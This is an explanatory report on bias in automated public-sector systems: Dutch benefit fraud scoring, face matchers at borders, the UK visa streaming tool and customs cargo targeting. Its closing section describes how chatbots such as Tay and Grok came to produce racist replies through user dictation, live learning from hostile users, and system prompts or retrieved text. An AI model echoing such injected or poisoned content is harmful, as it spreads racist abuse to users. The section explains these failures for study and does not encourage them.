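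The sources disagree about whether a human made the decision after the model selected someone. The University of Antwerp says the benefit stopped without any assessment by an official. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says an official assessed every selected application, though payment could be on hold in the meantime. The Antwerp account also describes a second algorithm, which looked for mistakes in parents' documents and automatically stopped the benefit if it found one. This may explain some of the disagreement.

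The recovery rules did the most financial damage. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or an incomplete payment of the parent's own share, could cost a family the whole benefit. The tax authority argued that the law did not allow it to demand repayment in proportion to the mistake, and the highest administrative court repeatedly agreed. The authority demanded between €27,500 and €30,000 on average, according to the University of Antwerp. It also had to recover enough money to fund its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

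These rules could treat groups unequally even without a model. Amnesty International reports that parents whom officials had flagged as fraudsters automatically received the "intent or gross negligence" label if they had to repay more than €3,000. Suppose two families each spend €8,000 on childcare and forget to sign the contract. The poorer family received 96% of the cost and must repay €7,680, while the richer one received a third and must repay about €2,670. If an official flags both as fraudsters, only the poorer family gets the label and loses the right to pay in instalments. Families from ethnic minorities more often had low incomes, so the threshold could account for part of the sevenfold difference.

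The tax authority also kept a separate blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility, in which it registered people whom its staff suspected of fraud. Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the data protection authority, said that for more than six years the tax authority had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters, and that some were refused a payment plan or debt restructuring. In 2022 the state secretary for finance acknowledged that some of the tax authority's conduct within the FSV amounted to institutional racism. Parliament asked the cabinet to inform everyone on the list, but the cabinet explained in a letter to the Tweede Kamer that it first had to work out how, because there were so many people to inform.

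An entry in the FSV shows only that someone suspected a person of wrongdoing. A model trained with these entries as labels would therefore learn to predict who is suspected. The regulator does not mention the FSV in its description of how the childcare model was trained, so there is no good reason to assume that its labels came from there.

### Fines and compensation

Parents who could not repay lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up under the strain. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the tax authority had treated 232 families disproportionately harshly, but the scandal did not attract wide public attention until 2018. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the use of applicants' nationality, Computable reports. The state secretary had already accepted the regulator's findings, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris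 van Financiën* (2021).

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and more to those with larger losses. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. At €30,000 or more each, these first payments must have cost at least €570 million, which is more than the €500 million fund that the University of Antwerp says the government created. The university also says the Bulgarian fraud caused losses of about €10 million.

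Complicated procedures and changing political demands slowed the payments, and by late 2021 it was clear that some parents would wait years. Amnesty also objected that the scheme paid nothing specifically for discrimination. Parents whom the model had selected partly because of their nationality received the same minimum payment as other parents in the scheme.

### The student-grant checks

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a profile to look for students who falsely claimed the higher grant for living away from home. Research showed in 2023 that its checks fell mainly on students from migrant backgrounds. A profile can have this effect without using nationality if another input, such as the distance to the parents' home, acts as a proxy. The government apologised, repaid the fines and compensated the students, according to *Commission*, a 2026 article in Delta, Delft University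 of Technology's news site. DUO is developing a new system that will undergo an independent audit before use, but a state commission has called for an end to such profiling.

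## Screening travellers: face matching and visa risk scores

Border agencies use face matchers to help check whether a traveller is the person in the passport, and risk scores to help judge how likely the traveller is to break the rules. A face matcher may confuse members of a group because its developers trained it on too few faces from that group. A risk score may keep directing officials to the same nationalities because officials checked those most in the past.

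### How a face matcher compares photographs

At an automatic passport gate, a face matcher compares the photograph in the passport with one taken on the spot. It finds the face in each picture and aligns it. A neural network, a learned model with a very large number of adjustable weights, then turns each face into a list of numbers called a template. The matcher calculates a similarity score for the two templates. If the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner has chosen, the gate opens.

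Suppose a template had only two numbers, and the system matched any two templates less than 2 apart. Ana's passport photo gives (2, 7) and her live photo gives (2, 6). The distance is 1, so the gate opens. If a stranger tries to use her passport, his live photo gives (8, 3), which is about 7 away from her passport photo, so the gate stays shut.

The network learns to produce such templates from photographs labelled with each person's identity. Its builders adjust the weights until the templates for pictures of one person are close together and those for different people are far apart. Every pair of different people in the training data helps the network learn to tell faces apart, and the most useful pairs for learning about a group are those in which both people belong to it. A group with a hundredth as many people supplies only about a ten-thousandth as many of these pairs, since 10,000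 people make about 50 million pairs and 100 people make 4,950.

A network trained mostly on Europeans may therefore rely on features that vary a lot among Europeans, such as hair colour, and learn little about what distinguishes West Africans from one another. Two West African women might get the templates (5, 5) and (6, 5). Because these are only 1 apart, the gate would let either woman through on the other's passport, even if both photographs were perfect.

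A face-matching system makes a false match when it links photographs of two different people, and a missed match when it fails to link two photographs of the same person. At a gate, a false match helps an impostor, while a missed match delays an honest traveller, who can usually try again. When an agency searches a watchlist or a database of earlier visa applicants, a false match is much worse for the traveller. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, warn that it could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

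### The 2019 tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face matchers that developers submit. For their 2019 NIST report, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

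False matches on good-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than among men, and more common among children and the elderly than among the middle-aged.

Some algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern and had low false match rates for East Asian faces. This is good but indirect evidence that training data matter. The developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on, but NIST does not examine how the algorithms it tests were trained. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of the tests, says only that under-representation in the training images *can* cause the differences.

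NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, more firmly attributes the differences both to training data that lack diversity and to developers who do not train their algorithms to equalise false match rates. The second cause resembles the choice of target in the tax case, because a developer who tries only to lower the overall error rate has little reason to equalise error rates between groups.

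Some public debate about these systems relies on evidence about a different technology. Grother and colleagues point out that two widely cited studies, which found poor accuracy for Black women, tested programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Those programs do not compare two faces, as a passport gate does, so their error rates are weak evidence of a gate's accuracy.

### The differences in 2025 and 2026

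Face matchers have become much more accurate since 2019, but most still make more errors with some groups than others. In a June 2026 presentation, Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, showed how often one algorithm wrongly matched two different men aged 20 to 35 from the same country:

| Country of birth | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
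| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The same threshold applied to everyone, with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. A buyer who relied on that figure would underestimate the rate for young men from Ghana by a factor of more than 20. The gap widens when sex and age also differ. NIST puts the same algorithm's rate for Nigerian women over 65 at 1 in 72, more than 200 times the rate for young Polish men.

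These rates matter most in searches, where the system compares one traveller with many people. If p is the false match rate and N is the number of people on a list, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 young men from Poland against a list of 100 other young Polish men, and does the same with young men from Ghana. At the rates in the table, about 42 of the Polish travellers and 625 of the Ghanaian ones would have at least one false match. An agency would normally choose a stricter threshold for such a search, but would then miss more of the people it was looking for.

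Differences in error rates between groups depend heavily on the algorithm. NIST searched a database of about 350,000 people for faces of people who were not in it, and set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women gave a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was roughly 40%, about 200 times as high. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the algorithms more chances to match East Asian women wrongly, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap.

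NIST advises owners of face-matching systems to know their own algorithm and to set the match threshold for the group with the most false matches. A human check is a weaker safeguard than it may seem because, according to Grother, software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when people are under time pressure, as at a border, or looking at faces from a group they are not used to.

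### Photographs taken at the US border

The 2019 tests also used photographs of travellers entering the United States. In these photographs, the algorithms missed matches more often for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, and the difference was larger among older people. In American police mugshots, however, the algorithms missed matches least often for white and African American people.

Grother and colleagues trace this difference to the quality of the photographs. Police take mugshots with equipment standardised to photograph people of all races well. Border photographs fall short of the usual standards because officers have little time and limited control over the surroundings. A camera can underexpose dark skin or sit too low for a tall traveller, and either fault gives the network less information about the face.

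Adding more African faces to the training data might do little to correct this fault, though better lighting might help. The figures come from running algorithms on real border photographs, so they do not show how many travellers were held up. Some travellers who failed a first match would have got through on a second attempt.

### How equal groups can get unequal checks

Developers can fill gaps in a face matcher's training data by collecting more faces. A visa risk score, however, is trained on the results of officials' checks, and officials find breaches only among the people they check.

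Suppose travellers of two nationalities, A and B, each break the rules in 10% of cases. Officials make 1,000 checks, and for historical reasons 600 fall on A and 400 on B, so they find 60 breaches among A and 40 among B. If the agency divides the next 1,000 checks in proportion to these finds, A gets 600 again. On average the skew stays the same, and A looks like the bigger problem in each year's figures.

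An agency may also concentrate its checks where the risk looks highest. Suppose the checks follow the square of the finds. The squares are 3,600 and 1,600, so A's share rises to 3,600 / 5,200, or 69%. The same rule then gives:

| Round | Share of checks on A | Breaches found in A | Breaches found in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 69% | 69 | 31 |
| 3 | 84% | 84 | 16 |
| 4 | 96% | 96 | 4 |
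| 5 | 99.8% | 100 | 0 |

B's travellers break the rules as often as A's, but by the fifth round officials make only about two checks on them, too few to estimate their violation rate. In the first round, the agency could have spotted the mistake by dividing the violations found by the number of checks, which gives 10% for both A and B.

### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the same problem in software that tells police where to patrol. They imagined an urn with red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The model rests on these assumptions:

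- A single officer covers two areas and visits one each day, with a probability that depends on the counts so far.
- The system records only the number of crimes found.
- The officer finds crime at the area's true rate, which stays constant.
- All the data come from the officer's visits, and residents report nothing.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits to each settles at a random value, whose likely range depends on how many balls of each colour the urn starts with. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the officer will usually end up going to the red area on 50% to 70% of days. With 6 red and 4 black, the result could easily be anywhere from 30% to 86%. Running the system for longer does not correct the split to reflect the equal crime rates.

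If the crime rate is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the system eventually sends the officer only to the second, even though it has only 52% of the crime. Allocation in proportion to finds therefore preserves the skew between equal groups, but eventually concentrates entirely on one group when the groups differ slightly.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they do not depend on where the officer went. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the first area's fair share of visits is about 48%. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives that area 46% if reports and the officer's own finds have equal weight, but only 38% if reports have a tenth of the weight. A border agency could weaken its own loop in a similar way by using exit records, which show who overstayed, or random checks, which some customs services use.

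The assumption that officers find crime at the true rate is optimistic. A visa refusal is a judgement, so officials' suspicion can affect it directly. The labels are also selective, as in lending, because the outcome is known only for applicants who were approved.

### The British streaming tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced an automated "streaming tool" for visa applications in 2015. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports that the tool used data including nationality to rate each application red, amber or green. The rating showed caseworkers how risky an application was supposed to be. The Home Office was then processing about 2.9 million applications a year, according to an earlier report from the same office, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon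 and Istanbul*.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court in 2020 with the help of Foxglove, a non-profit technology campaign group. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* describes a secret list of suspect nationalities whose applicants automatically got a red rating. Their applications faced closer, more sceptical scrutiny, took longer and were much more likely to fail, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by the claimants' barristers.

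JCWI argued that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race, in breach of the Equality Act 2010. It also called the tool irrational because of a feedback loop. BBC News reported that the claimants said the Home Office used visa decision rates to choose which countries went on the list. The list led to red ratings, red ratings led to more refusals, and the refusals then justified keeping a country on the list.

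A hypothetical example shows how such a loop could keep a nationality on the list. Suppose officials refuse 10% of applicants after an ordinary check and 15% after a suspicious one, whatever their nationality, and a country is listed if its refusal rate exceeds 12%. One country's rate reaches 13% by chance, so it is listed. The next year its applicants face suspicious checks, which raise its rate to 15% and keep it on the list indefinitely. Even dividing refusals by applications would not reveal the mistake, because the extra suspicion has raised the refusal rate itself.

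The loop depends on caseworkers reacting to the colour. The inspectorate had warned in 2017 that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". It also found that the Home Office's quality checks took no account of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. A red rating could lead caseworkers to search a file for problems until they found one, as a high score could in the Dutch case.

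### Withdrawal without a judgment

According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office said the tool showed whether an application might need more or less scrutiny, so that staff could process applications "as efficiently as possible". The department also had some legal basis for using nationality, because British law lets a minister authorise closer scrutiny of applicants of particular nationalities. Neal notes that such an authorisation was in force at the time.

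In a letter of 3 August 2020, the government's lawyers said that the Home Office would stop using the streaming tool while it redesigned the process, and that it would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality in the redesign. The Home Office suspended the tool within days. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) describes the legal claim and the lawyers' reply.

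Chai Patel of JCWI said the decision "effectively concedes the claim", according to the immigration news service EIN. The Home Office did not accept the allegations, and it withdrew the tool before a court could rule on whether the tool was unlawful or how strong the feedback loop was. The account of the loop therefore comes largely from the claimants, although the inspectorate's earlier warning about caseworkers supports part of it.

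The tool may not have used machine learning. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024), government minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament in October 2024 that the tool had not used artificial intelligence. According to the claimants, past decisions influenced new ones through a list of countries, which does not require a model that retrains itself. Buyers who check only machine-learning products for feedback loops could therefore miss one in a simpler tool, such as a spreadsheet.

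### The systems that replaced it

In August 2020 the Home Office switched to an interim system for visit visas that did not use nationality. Staff checked each application form by hand for four things:

- recent travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in most of western and central Europe, within the past five years
- a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income
- two years in work, for either the applicant or a financial sponsor
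- a stay of less than a month.

An application with at least three of these went to a junior caseworker as "non-complex". Any other went to a more senior one.

These inputs can still act as proxies for nationality. A £2,000 trip passes the second test only if the applicant earns at least £20,000 a year, which is far more common in some countries than in others. Past travel can also create a small feedback loop, because someone who was refused a visa cannot build up a record of visits to Britain, much as someone who was refused a loan cannot build up a record of repaying it.

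On 30 October 2021, new guidance reintroduced a list of nationalities that could face more rigorous checks under a ministerial authorisation. The following month the Home Office partly automated the system. Neal's inspectors visited two decision centres and sampled 100 applications. They found that the system appeared to comply with equality law and to identify complex applications accurately, and that caseworkers generally decided cases on their merits. But they also found too little routine checking of how well the system worked, and some caseworkers relied on unvetted sources of information. The Home Office welcomed the finding that the new system had "designed out" the old tool's ethical problems.

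A revised version started in April 2023, and the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023) explains how it sorts applications:

1. It looks for matches with risk profiles, which are combinations of facts that the Home Office links to immigration abuse, and with contact details from earlier fraudulent applications. A match leads to closer scrutiny.
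2. It looks for a single strong sign that a case is simple or complex, such as a record of obeying the rules on past visits to Britain, or a declared criminal conviction.
3. For the remaining cases, it counts how many of nine favourable facts apply. An application needs at least three to count as non-complex, including one that staff can check against official data or other objective evidence.

An example risk profile in the guidance covers first-time travellers of a listed nationality who live in their own country and work for a particular employer whose staff have submitted forged bank statements. This is much narrower than a red rating for a whole country. Senior caseworkers can also see which profile an application matched, whereas the Dutch officials could not see why a score was high.

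The Home Office describes the system as "basic algorithms" and says it is neither machine learning nor automated decision-making. Caseworkers must not grant or refuse a visa because of the routing. The routing still has some influence on what happens next, because junior caseworkers can grant visas but must pass an application to a senior colleague if they have doubts.

Every profile needs statistical support and an assessment of its effect on equality, and a profile that uses nationality also needs ministerial authorisation. These requirements may not prevent a new feedback loop if the statistics come from the extra checks on listed nationalities. Figures on overstaying, or results from randomly chosen applications, would be safer sources.

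The Home Office has since extended this kind of routing to other visas. It has routed student applications this way since August 2023, under its *Complexity application routing solution* for study visas, updated in April 2025. It added refugee family reunion on 2 April 2025, according to its *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) for that route. UK Visas and Immigration published *Complexity application routing solution (family)* (2025), its guidance for marriage and other family visas, the same month.

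The European Union has planned a similar system on a larger scale. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"*, published when the Home Office withdrew the British tool, reports that the EU intended to use "screening rules" and "risk indicators" to assess all applicants for short-stay Schengen visas. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, expected these to raise many of the same risks.

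## Customs models trained only on inspected cargo

Customs services sort cargo much as the Home Office sorts visa applications. They can open only a small share of shipments, and they learn whether a shipment broke the rules mainly by inspecting it. A model trained on the inspection results therefore has selective labels, like a loan model. But customs services can get the missing labels more easily than lenders can, because they only have to open a container rather than risk a loan.

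### From declaration to search

Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, describe how cargo passes through Toamasina, the main port of Madagascar, which uses a software system found in more than 100 countries:

1. The importer, or a broker acting for the importer, files an electronic declaration with the type of goods and their value, weight and origin.
2. Risk analysts give the declaration a score from 1 to 9 and recommend a channel. Blue means release without inspection, yellow a check of the documents and red a physical search.
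3. The software assigns an inspector, who can change the channel.
4. The inspector corrects the declaration if necessary and records any fraud.
5. The importer pays the duties and any fine, and customs releases the goods.

Shipments in the blue channel produce no label. A document check produces a weak one, because invoices are easy to fake.

Published models are mostly built to predict undervaluation, in which an importer declares a price below the real one to pay less duty. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) counts only undervaluation as fraud. In Madagascar's records, undervaluation makes up 67% of fraud and understated quantities another 27%. Many models also predict how much extra tax a search would bring in. A model with these targets helps raise revenue, but it does not learn which containers hold drugs or weapons.

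Most customs offices inspect only 1–5% of imports, according to *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020). In Singh and colleagues' figures for 90 countries, about 40% of countries physically inspect less than 5% of shipments, but more than a quarter inspect at least 30%.

Customs services still make limited use of learned models. In the World Customs Organization's *Results of the WCO Smart Customs Survey* (2024), 12 of the 116 customs services that replied had fully deployed artificial intelligence or machine learning. Another 43 were developing or piloting it, and 45 were considering it. These figures cover every use in customs, so fewer services may use it to target cargo. The organisation has 186 members, and those interested in technology may have been more likely to reply.

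### Searching to find fraud and searching to learn

A customs service that always searches the shipments with the highest scores finds the most fraud of the kinds it already knows. To discover new kinds, it also has to search some shipments that look harmless. Computer scientists call the first type of search "exploitation" and the second "exploration".

Suppose a customs service receives 10,000 declarations a week and can search 500 shipments. Based on its records, it considers the 1,000 shipments of shoes high-risk, and 30% of them are undervalued, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. Then importers of phone parts, who account for 2,000 of those 9,000, begin undervaluing 40% of their shipments.

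Service A searches the 500 shipments with the highest scores, all of which are shoes. Service B searches 450 shipments of shoes and 50 chosen at random from all the remaining shipments.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds found in week 1 | 150 | about 140 |
| Phone-part shipments searched in week 1 | 0 | about 10 |
| Latest evidence on phone parts | 1% undervalued (old records) | 40% undervalued (4 of 10) |
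| Frauds found in week 2 | 150 | about 185 |

Service A has no sign that anything has changed. It finds 150 frauds a week, as before, and 30% of its searches still succeed. But it used to catch 38% of all undervalued shipments (150 of 390) and now catches 13% (150 of 1,170). Service B finds about 10 fewer frauds than A in the first week, then moves its 450 targeted searches to phone parts and finds about 35 more in the second.

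Service B's new estimate is rough. With four frauds in 10 searches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, though even 12% is far above the old figure. The service must also give recent results enough weight. If its training data include 1,000 old searches of phone parts with 10 frauds, the new results raise the average only from 1% to 1.4%. A model that weights all records equally would still not flag phone parts.

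Fifty random searches a week can also take a while to reveal a smaller fraud. If only 40 shipments a week were involved, Service B would find one about every five weeks. But the random searches let Service B estimate how much fraud its scores miss, which Service A has no way to do. Service B finds about five frauds in its 50 random searches, which suggests that roughly 10% of the shipments it didn't target are undervalued.

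### A simulation with African import records

Kim and colleagues tested this trade-off on import records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Customs officers there had inspected nearly every shipment, so the researchers knew the outcome even for shipments that a more selective service would have released without inspection.

The simulated customs service starts by searching every shipment, then cuts its search rate by 10 percentage points a week until it reaches 10%. Each week it retrains its model on the results of its own searches. One version always searches the shipments its model scores highest. Another chooses a tenth of its searches at random, which is 1% of all imports once the search rate reaches 10%. The table shows the extra tax each version collected as a share of the most it could have collected by searching 10% of shipments. The figures are 13-week averages.

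| Country | Shipments with fraud | Highest scores only | With a tenth picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.64% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 4.12% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 8.16% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the model that selected only the highest-scoring cargo for inspection failed badly, and trade patterns there had changed. From 2017, for example, a new country was the main source of one class of goods. The random inspections could directly bring in only about 1% of the available revenue, so nearly all of the improvement came from what the model learned from them.

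In one case from country T, the simulated customs service released 59 shipments from the same importer, eight of them fraudulent, before an exploratory search found a fraud. After retraining, the model caught later frauds.

Kim and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways to explore, such as choosing varied shipments with uncertain predictions. In country T, these methods raised the result only from 56.7% to between 57.5% and 57.7%. The researchers advise customs services to begin with a simple method. A service can also use random picks to estimate its overall fraud rate, which is harder with shipments chosen for their uncertainty.

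Exploration does not always help. On an artificial dataset covering one year, random picks slightly lowered the result, from 30.3% to 29.1%. The best share of exploratory searches ranged from 1% in country M to 30% in country T. The importers in these records knew that customs would inspect almost everything. If officers searched only one shipment in 10, more importers might cheat, and in new ways, which would make exploration more valuable than it was in the simulation.

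### Learning from shipments nobody searched

GraphFC, Singh and colleagues' model, also learns from unsearched shipments. It links shipments that share an importer or a product code and learns patterns from all of them, then trains on the labeled ones. This lets it score a new importer from other shipments of the same product.

The researchers tested GraphFC on data from three countries, A, B and C. B and C are probably the countries Kim and colleagues called N and T, judging by the numbers of importers and the fraud rates. The GraphFC researchers hid 95% of the labels in the training data and measured how much fraud each model would find if customs searched the 5% of later shipments it ranked riskiest. In B, GraphFC found 40.5% of the fraud, compared with 11.5% for the model Kim and colleagues had used. In C it found 28.2%, against 24.9% for the older model, but in A it found slightly less,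 11.8% against 12.9%.

Singh and colleagues hid labels at random, so the remaining 5% were a fair sample of all shipments. A real customs service has labels for the 5% it considered most suspicious. The test therefore shows that GraphFC can work with few labels, but doesn't show whether it can work when those labels come from a skewed sample.

In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) asked which ways of choosing cases to investigate let a model learn correctly in the long run. They studied insurers, which, like customs services, see fraud only in the cases they investigate. In their model, the probability of fraud is g(x′θ), where x is the recorded facts about a claim, θ is the weight of each fact, and g is a function that turns the weighted sum into a probability. A strategy is "consistent" if the estimates of θ settle on the true weights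 as investigations accumulate.

They compared a policy of always investigating the claims with the highest predicted probability to a lottery in which each claim's chance is proportional to that probability. A claim with a 30% risk is then 30 times as likely to be picked as one with a 1% risk. In the example of shoes and phone parts, the lottery would lead to about 385 searches of shoes and 26 of phone parts in the first week. The service would find about 127 frauds, fewer than A or B, but it would have more than twice as many labels for phone parts as B.

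In simulations by Revelas and colleagues, the highest-score strategy could fail to learn the true weights, while the lottery appeared to succeed. They also proved that the usual formula for updating the model stays correct under both strategies, as long as the choice of cases depends only on past results. The failure therefore comes from missing evidence rather than from the formula, because a service that keeps investigating the same kind of case never collects the evidence that would correct a wrong weight elsewhere.

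The general conditions for success are still a conjecture. The theory also assumes that the true weights never change, whereas the importers of phone parts changed their behaviour. It supports random selection even when the weights stay fixed, but doesn't show how quickly a customs service would notice a new fraud.

### When inspectors leave fraud out of the records

Random searches produce accurate labels only if inspectors record what they find. In Toamasina, the software was supposed to assign declarations to inspectors at random, with more going to those who worked faster. Chalendard and colleagues compared the share of each broker's declarations that each inspector handled with the share expected by chance. Between January 2015 and November 2017, about 10% of declarations went to an inspector who handled that broker's declarations far more often than expected.

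These declarations showed more signs of tax evasion than others, yet inspectors cleared them faster and recorded fraud less often. The researchers conclude that brokers bribed staff to get the inspectors they wanted. They did not observe any bribes, but the suspicious pairings of brokers and inspectors almost disappeared when an outside company took over assigning inspectors. The pairings returned within months, after customs staff found a way to withhold 7.2% of declarations from the company.

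If some inspectors underreport fraud, a model trained on their records could send searches to the wrong people. Suppose two brokers each file 100 declarations. The first has 40 undervalued shipments, but a friendly inspector records only four. The second has 10, and an honest inspector records them all. The model learns a fraud rate of 4% for the first broker and 10% for the second, so it directs more searches at the second, even though the first undervalued four times as many shipments. Picking shipments at random would not correct this if the same inspector still handled the first broker's cargo.

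The labels also depend on what inspectors are told. For about 6% of declarations, chosen because they look risky, an outside company sends inspectors in Madagascar a detailed report on what the goods should cost. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, estimate that these reports raised the share of declarations recorded as fraudulent by 21.7 percentage points. The effect is this large because opening a container can reveal undeclared goods but not a false price.

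Even honest inspectors can therefore create a feedback loop like the one alleged in the British visa system. They are more likely to find a false price in a shipment with a high risk score, while the same fraud in a shipment with a low score may enter the training data as "no fraud".

The researchers also ran an experiment in which customs analysts wrote more detailed comments on randomly chosen risky declarations. The comments raised recorded fraud by 3.1 points where inspectors had no price report. Telling inspectors that someone would monitor their decisions led them to scan more containers but not to record more fraud.

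Inspectors recorded fraud less often for undervalued shipments that could yield more than $10,000 in tax than for smaller shipments with similar undervaluation. The labels are therefore least reliable for some of the most costly frauds.

Inspectors could also have a reason to record fraud that did not happen, because they receive 5–20% of the fines they issue. The researchers think the records still reflect real fraud well, because evasion is so common in Madagascar, but they could not measure extortion. Neither study trained a targeting model on the records, so it is unclear how much these faults would distort one.

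### Who gets searched too often

Kim and colleagues' model used past fraud rates as inputs. It marked an importer, broker, product code or country of origin as high-risk if its fraud rate was above the 90th percentile. An honest firm could look riskier because other firms had committed fraud on the same product or on goods from the same country.

In country T, the version that selected only the highest-scoring shipments made 410,949 searches, all on shipments from 1,392 importers, about 1% of the total. Of these searches, 255,221 were on shipments from 785 importers that the version with exploration did not search, an average of 325 per importer. Only 5.9% of these shipments were fraudulent, compared with 8.16% of all shipments in the country. The exploratory searches that only the other version made found fraud at almost the same rate, 5.8%. The first version kept selecting shipments from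 these 785 importers even though its high scores for them had become nearly useless for finding fraud.

Exploration spreads searches across more importers. In the same simulation, 41,100 exploratory searches fell on 8,744 importers, an average of about five each. Most of these shipments were legitimate too, so the service would delay many more firms, but each far less often.

None of these cargo studies measured results by the race, religion, sex or national origin of the importing firms' owners, so they don't show whether cargo targeting harms protected groups. The models use the goods' country of origin, which could act as a proxy for an owner's background if immigrants often import from the countries they came from. Researchers would need data on owners to test this, and Kim and colleagues' import records contain none.

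### Recommended safeguards

Kim and colleagues write that many customs offices already reserve a small number of searches for randomly chosen cargo, but they do not give the number of offices or the size of the samples.

The World Customs Organization's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025) also advises officers to review a model's recommendations and be able to explain their decisions. It advises services to test models regularly for bias and keep detailed records of how they process data. A consultant wrote the report with funding from China Customs, and the World Customs Organization did not formally approve it. This advice does not show how many services follow it. In the 2024 survey, 32 services said they needed training in ethics, while 97 wanted technical skills.

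The report relies heavily on human review, which it says needs a strong integrity policy to limit bias and corruption. Toamasina shows why the integrity policy matters, since inspectors there already had the final say. The report also suggests retraining models on officers' feedback. Unless a service checks the officers' work, for instance by having a second inspector repeat some searches, the model will learn their omissions as well as their expertise.

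## Chatbots that turned racist after release

Several chatbots have produced racist messages within hours or weeks of their release. Unlike a customs model, which learns from inspectors' records of cargo, a chatbot learns from what people wrote about almost anything, including each other. A chatbot can also pick up racism from its users after release. This is a common explanation for the racist messages, but the evidence for it is weak even in the most famous case, Microsoft's Tay.

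### How a language model learns to write

Most current chatbots use a large language model, a neural network that continues text. Its builders collect an enormous amount of text, including books, academic papers and social media posts. They give the network a passage without its next word, and the network assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training program adjusts the network's weights so that the actual next word gets a slightly higher probability. (Real models use pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) After a huge number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly.

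The collected text is the training data, and each next word is a label. Nobody has to record these labels separately, so the datasets can be very large. But a label shows only what somebody wrote, even if it was false or hateful.

Suppose the training data contain 100 sentences that begin "People from Northtown are". Eighty are from newspapers, and eight of those continue with an insult. The other 20 are from an angry online forum, and 18 of those do the same. A model that ignored the surrounding text would put the probability of an insult at 26%. A good model also uses the style of the passage, so it puts the probability at 10% after text that reads like a newspaper and 90% after text that reads like the forum.

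To write a reply, the program picks the next word using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get a harmless answer many times and then an offensive one. If one reply in 1,000 is offensive, a test of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of finding none. At that rate, a chatbot that posts 96,000 replies, about as many as Tay did, would produce around 96 offensive ones.

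Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* describes two other ways developers then shape the replies. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, for instance by training the model on examples of good answers. This can make the insult about Northtown much less likely, but the model may still be able to produce it. Developers also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt doesn't change the weights, but it affects the replies because the model continues the whole text in front of it. An instruction to match the tone of an angry forum can therefore bring the insult back.

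Many chatbots also retrieve material, such as web pages or earlier posts in a thread. The program adds this material to the text that the model continues, so it can influence the reply just as an instruction can.

### Four routes to a racist reply

| Route | Where the offensive content comes from | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Copying on request | A user dictates it | Tay |
| Learning while live | Users' messages become new training data | A hobbyist's chatbot |
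| Prejudice in the original text | The training data contained it before release | Lee Luda |
| Instructions or retrieved material | A prompt calls up what the model learned earlier, or the program retrieves offensive text | Grok |

The route determines the repair. A developer can delete a bad instruction in minutes, but that does nothing about prejudice in the weights.

Live learning is risky because a few persistent users can supply much of the new data. If 1,000 ordinary users send 10 messages each and 50 hostile users send 200 each, the hostile users make up less than 5% of users but write half of the messages. A chatbot that treats every message alike would then learn as much from the 50 hostile users as from the 1,000 ordinary ones.

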